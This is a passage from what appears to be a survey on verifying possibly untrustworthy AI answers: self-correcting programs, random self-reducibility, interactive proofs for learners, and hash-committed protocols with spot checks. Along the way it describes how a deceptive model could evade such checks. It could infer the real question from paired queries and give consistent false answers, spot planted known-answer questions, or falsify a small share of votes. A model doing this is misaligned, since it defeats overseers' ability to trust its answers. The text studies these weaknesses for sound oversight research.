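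A related method also repairs wrong answers. Suppose a program is meant to multiply a number by 37 and give the remainder after division by 101. The verifier needs the answer for 5, but the program may be wrong on exactly that input. The verifier picks a random number from 0 to 100, for example 60, and asks about 5 + 60 = 65 and about 60. The right answers are 82 and 99. Subtracting the second from the first gives −17, and adding 101 gives 84, the correct remainder for 5.

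In symbols, with all arithmetic on remainders,

$$f(x) = f(x + r) - f(r).$$

Taken separately, x + r and r are each equally likely to be any number. If the program is wrong on a fraction ε of inputs, the result is therefore wrong with probability at most 2ε, even if the program fails on x itself. For ε = 1%, the risk is at most 2%, and it falls below one in 10,000 if the verifier repeats the calculation five times with new random numbers and takes the majority answer.

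The verifier first has to establish that ε is small. *Self-testing/correcting with applications to numerical problems* (Rubinfeld, Luby and Blum, 1994) introduced a test that uses the same structure. The verifier picks random numbers a and b and checks whether f(a) + f(b) = f(a + b). For a version of this test on strings of bits, *A Theory for Probabilistic Polynomial-Time Reasoning* (2026) states that a program that differs from every linear function on a fraction ε of inputs fails with probability at least proportional to ε. A program that multiplies by 38 would pass too, so the verifier also needs some answers it knows are right.

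A program can pass this test and still make a few mistakes, as *Some Applications of Coding Theory in Computational Complexity* points out. The verifier therefore tests the program first and then corrects it, as Warmbrand (2003) describes in *A Guide to Self-Testing/Correcting Pairs*.

These methods also assume that a program's answer to one question doesn't depend on the other questions, but a stronger model's answers may. If the model is given 65 and 60 in the same conversation, it can work out that the verifier is trying to find the answer for 5, and can choose two false answers that fit together. To prevent this, the verifier would have to put the questions to separate copies of the model that can't communicate.

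### Which problems have the right structure

A problem is random self-reducible if the answer to any question can be worked out from the answers to randomly chosen ones. Feigenbaum and Fortnow, in *On the Random-Self-Reducibility of Complete Sets*, call this property a crucial ingredient in many of the original interactive proofs and program checkers. They also explain that such a problem is as hard on average as in the worst case, because a method that works on most random questions can be used to answer every question.

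Low-degree polynomials have the property. For a quadratic g, the verifier can pick a random number c and use

$$g(x) = 3\,g(x + c) - 3\,g(x + 2c) + g(x + 3c).$$

For a polynomial of degree d, the verifier needs d + 1 random questions, which multiplies the risk of error by up to d + 1. This method covers some very hard problems, such as computing the permanent of a matrix, which can count the ways to assign workers to jobs they are qualified for. For 20 workers, the verifier needs the permanents of 21 random matrices.

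Many other problems probably lack the property. In the property's simplest form, the verifier picks all its random questions at once. Feigenbaum and Fortnow prove that NP-complete problems, which include many kinds of scheduling, don't have this form unless a widely held belief in complexity theory is false. The result doesn't rule out versions in which later questions depend on earlier answers, or checkers based on other ideas, but Feigenbaum and Fortnow conclude that such checkers would have to use radically different techniques.

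Open-ended questions don't seem to have this structure. No one can add a random question to "Is this drug safe for this patient?" and later subtract it. Paraphrasing the question isn't a substitute, because every paraphrase is about the same patient, and a model with a false belief about the drug will probably get them all wrong.

### Checking a learner with a few random examples

The verifier may know nothing about the structure of the answers but have some real cases with known outcomes. *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning* (Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues, 2020) studies such a verifier. The prover proposes a prediction rule, and the verifier has to decide whether that rule is nearly as good as the best one in some class. Both can draw random examples from the same unknown distribution. The prover can't influence the verifier's examples, which serve as a sample from deployment.

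If the class contains a perfect rule, the task is easy. The verifier applies the proposed rule to its own examples and counts the mistakes. It needs on the order of 1/ε² examples to detect an error rate of ε. This number doesn't depend on how complex the class is, whereas the number needed to learn a rule grows with the complexity of the class.

Checking a proposed rule is harder when no rule is perfect. Suppose the proposed rule is wrong 15% of the time. The verifier can measure that error rate, but another rule might be wrong only 5% of the time. The prover therefore has to show that no rule in the class does much better than the proposed one.

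The choice can be divided this way for simple classes of rules. Suppose every rule in the class has a cutoff and predicts "yes" for all scores above it. The prover points out that 15% of all cases are "yes" with a score below 40, and another 15% are "no" with a score above 60. A cutoff low enough to get any of those "yes" cases right gets all of those "no" cases wrong, so every rule in the class is wrong at least 15% of the time. The verifier can check the two percentages on a few examples.

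Goldwasser and colleagues extend this to rules with d separate cutoffs. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the verifier needs about √d examples, compared with about d to learn a rule by itself. For d = 10,000, that is roughly 100 instead of 10,000. But the rule it accepts may make up to about twice as many errors as the best one. The verifier needs fewer examples because it tests whether they fit the prover's description of where the errors are. *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers* (2026) finds that this kind of verification is, in general, closely related to a testing problem of that sort. However, Goldwasser and colleagues construct another class for which verifying takes about as many examples as learning.

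In another setting, the prover can look up the answer to any question, while the verifier sees only random examples. The verifier runs a learning method that needs answers to chosen questions, and it asks the prover for them. It arranges the questions so that it already knows the answers to a random subset from its own examples. If it knew one answer in ten, a prover that lied 50 times would escape detection about 0.5% of the time. A prover that lied once would escape 90% of the time, so a single lie must not do much damage.

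This last idea is useful outside mathematics. A verifier can mix questions with known answers into the ones it needs answered, as long as the model can't tell the two kinds apart. In Goldwasser and colleagues' protocol, they look alike because the inputs are uniformly random. Real questions with known answers may be older, easier or more like exam questions, so a model could recognise them.

With open-ended questions, the verifier can still use a sample with known answers to measure how often the model is wrong. But the model can't prove that no other sensible way of answering would do better, because nobody can specify all the sensible ways. The existing protocols also don't quite fit. According to *Refereed Learning* (2025), work in this area mostly verifies a particular learning algorithm rather than evaluating an opaque model that somebody has already trained.

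### Proofs that tolerate some wrong answers

Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, combine commitment with random draws for tasks that depend on human judgement. They use a single prover and no opposing debater. The verifier has a procedure it could follow if it had time, such as asking a person 10,000 small questions and combining the answers. The prover carries out the procedure, predicting the person's answers, and claims a result.

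The prover commits to the full record of questions and answers with a hash tree. It then gives a short cryptographic proof that the procedure, with these answers, leads to the claimed result. The verifier opens 2/ε random entries, asks the person those questions, and rejects if any answer differs from the record.

The procedure has to be robust, meaning that its result stays the same if up to a fraction ε of the answers are wrong. A false result then requires more than a fraction ε of false entries, and the chance that the verifier opens none of them is at most

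$$(1-\varepsilon)^{2/\varepsilon} \le e^{-2} \approx 13.5\%.$$

For ε = 1%, the person answers 200 questions, whether the record has 10,000 entries or a million. Three independent runs lower the risk to about 0.25%. The guarantee holds as long as the prover can't break the cryptography, but Chen and colleagues also give less efficient versions that are secure against a prover with unlimited computing power.

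Some condition of this kind is unavoidable. Chen and colleagues cite a proof that no such protocol can work for every procedure. If a procedure's result depends on every answer being right, the verifier has to check them all.

The opening example from Chen and colleagues seems to run into this problem. A model writes a long legal contract, and one bad passage makes the whole contract bad, so the procedure isn't robust. Taking the majority vote of several people, which they suggest could make many tasks robust, would not be enough here. With 100 passages and many votes on each, a dishonest prover only has to falsify half of the votes on one passage, which is 0.5% of the record. The verifier would have to make 400 checks, when it could instead have a person read all 100 passages once.

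Robustness is more plausible when a conclusion rests on many independent pieces of evidence and isn't a close call. Li and colleagues show that robustness is a special case of the condition in their debate protocol, which lets the opponent check the more important subclaims more often. Their debaters can also break a claim down during the debate, whereas Chen and colleagues need the whole procedure at the start. If later questions depend on earlier answers, robustness becomes a stronger requirement, because one wrong answer can change all the questions that follow.

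Human error is a problem here too, as it was in Zhang and colleagues' long reviews. Chen and colleagues assume that human judgement always gives the same answer to the same question, so a single inconsistent answer among the 200 would make the verifier reject an honest record. To avoid this, the verifier would have to tolerate a few mismatches, but it would then need a larger sample to catch a dishonest prover.

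One check is enough for tasks whose answers follow a low-degree polynomial. The prover can commit to polynomials that encode its questions and answers, and any false answer changes almost every point on them. Chen and colleagues note that any database can be extended to such a polynomial. No such polynomial is known for human judgement.

Chen and colleagues haven't tested their protocols in practice, and they list as future work the question of which realistic oversight tasks are robust. They also leave open what to do when the verifier has no procedure to give the prover, as happens with tasks that people don't know how to do themselves.
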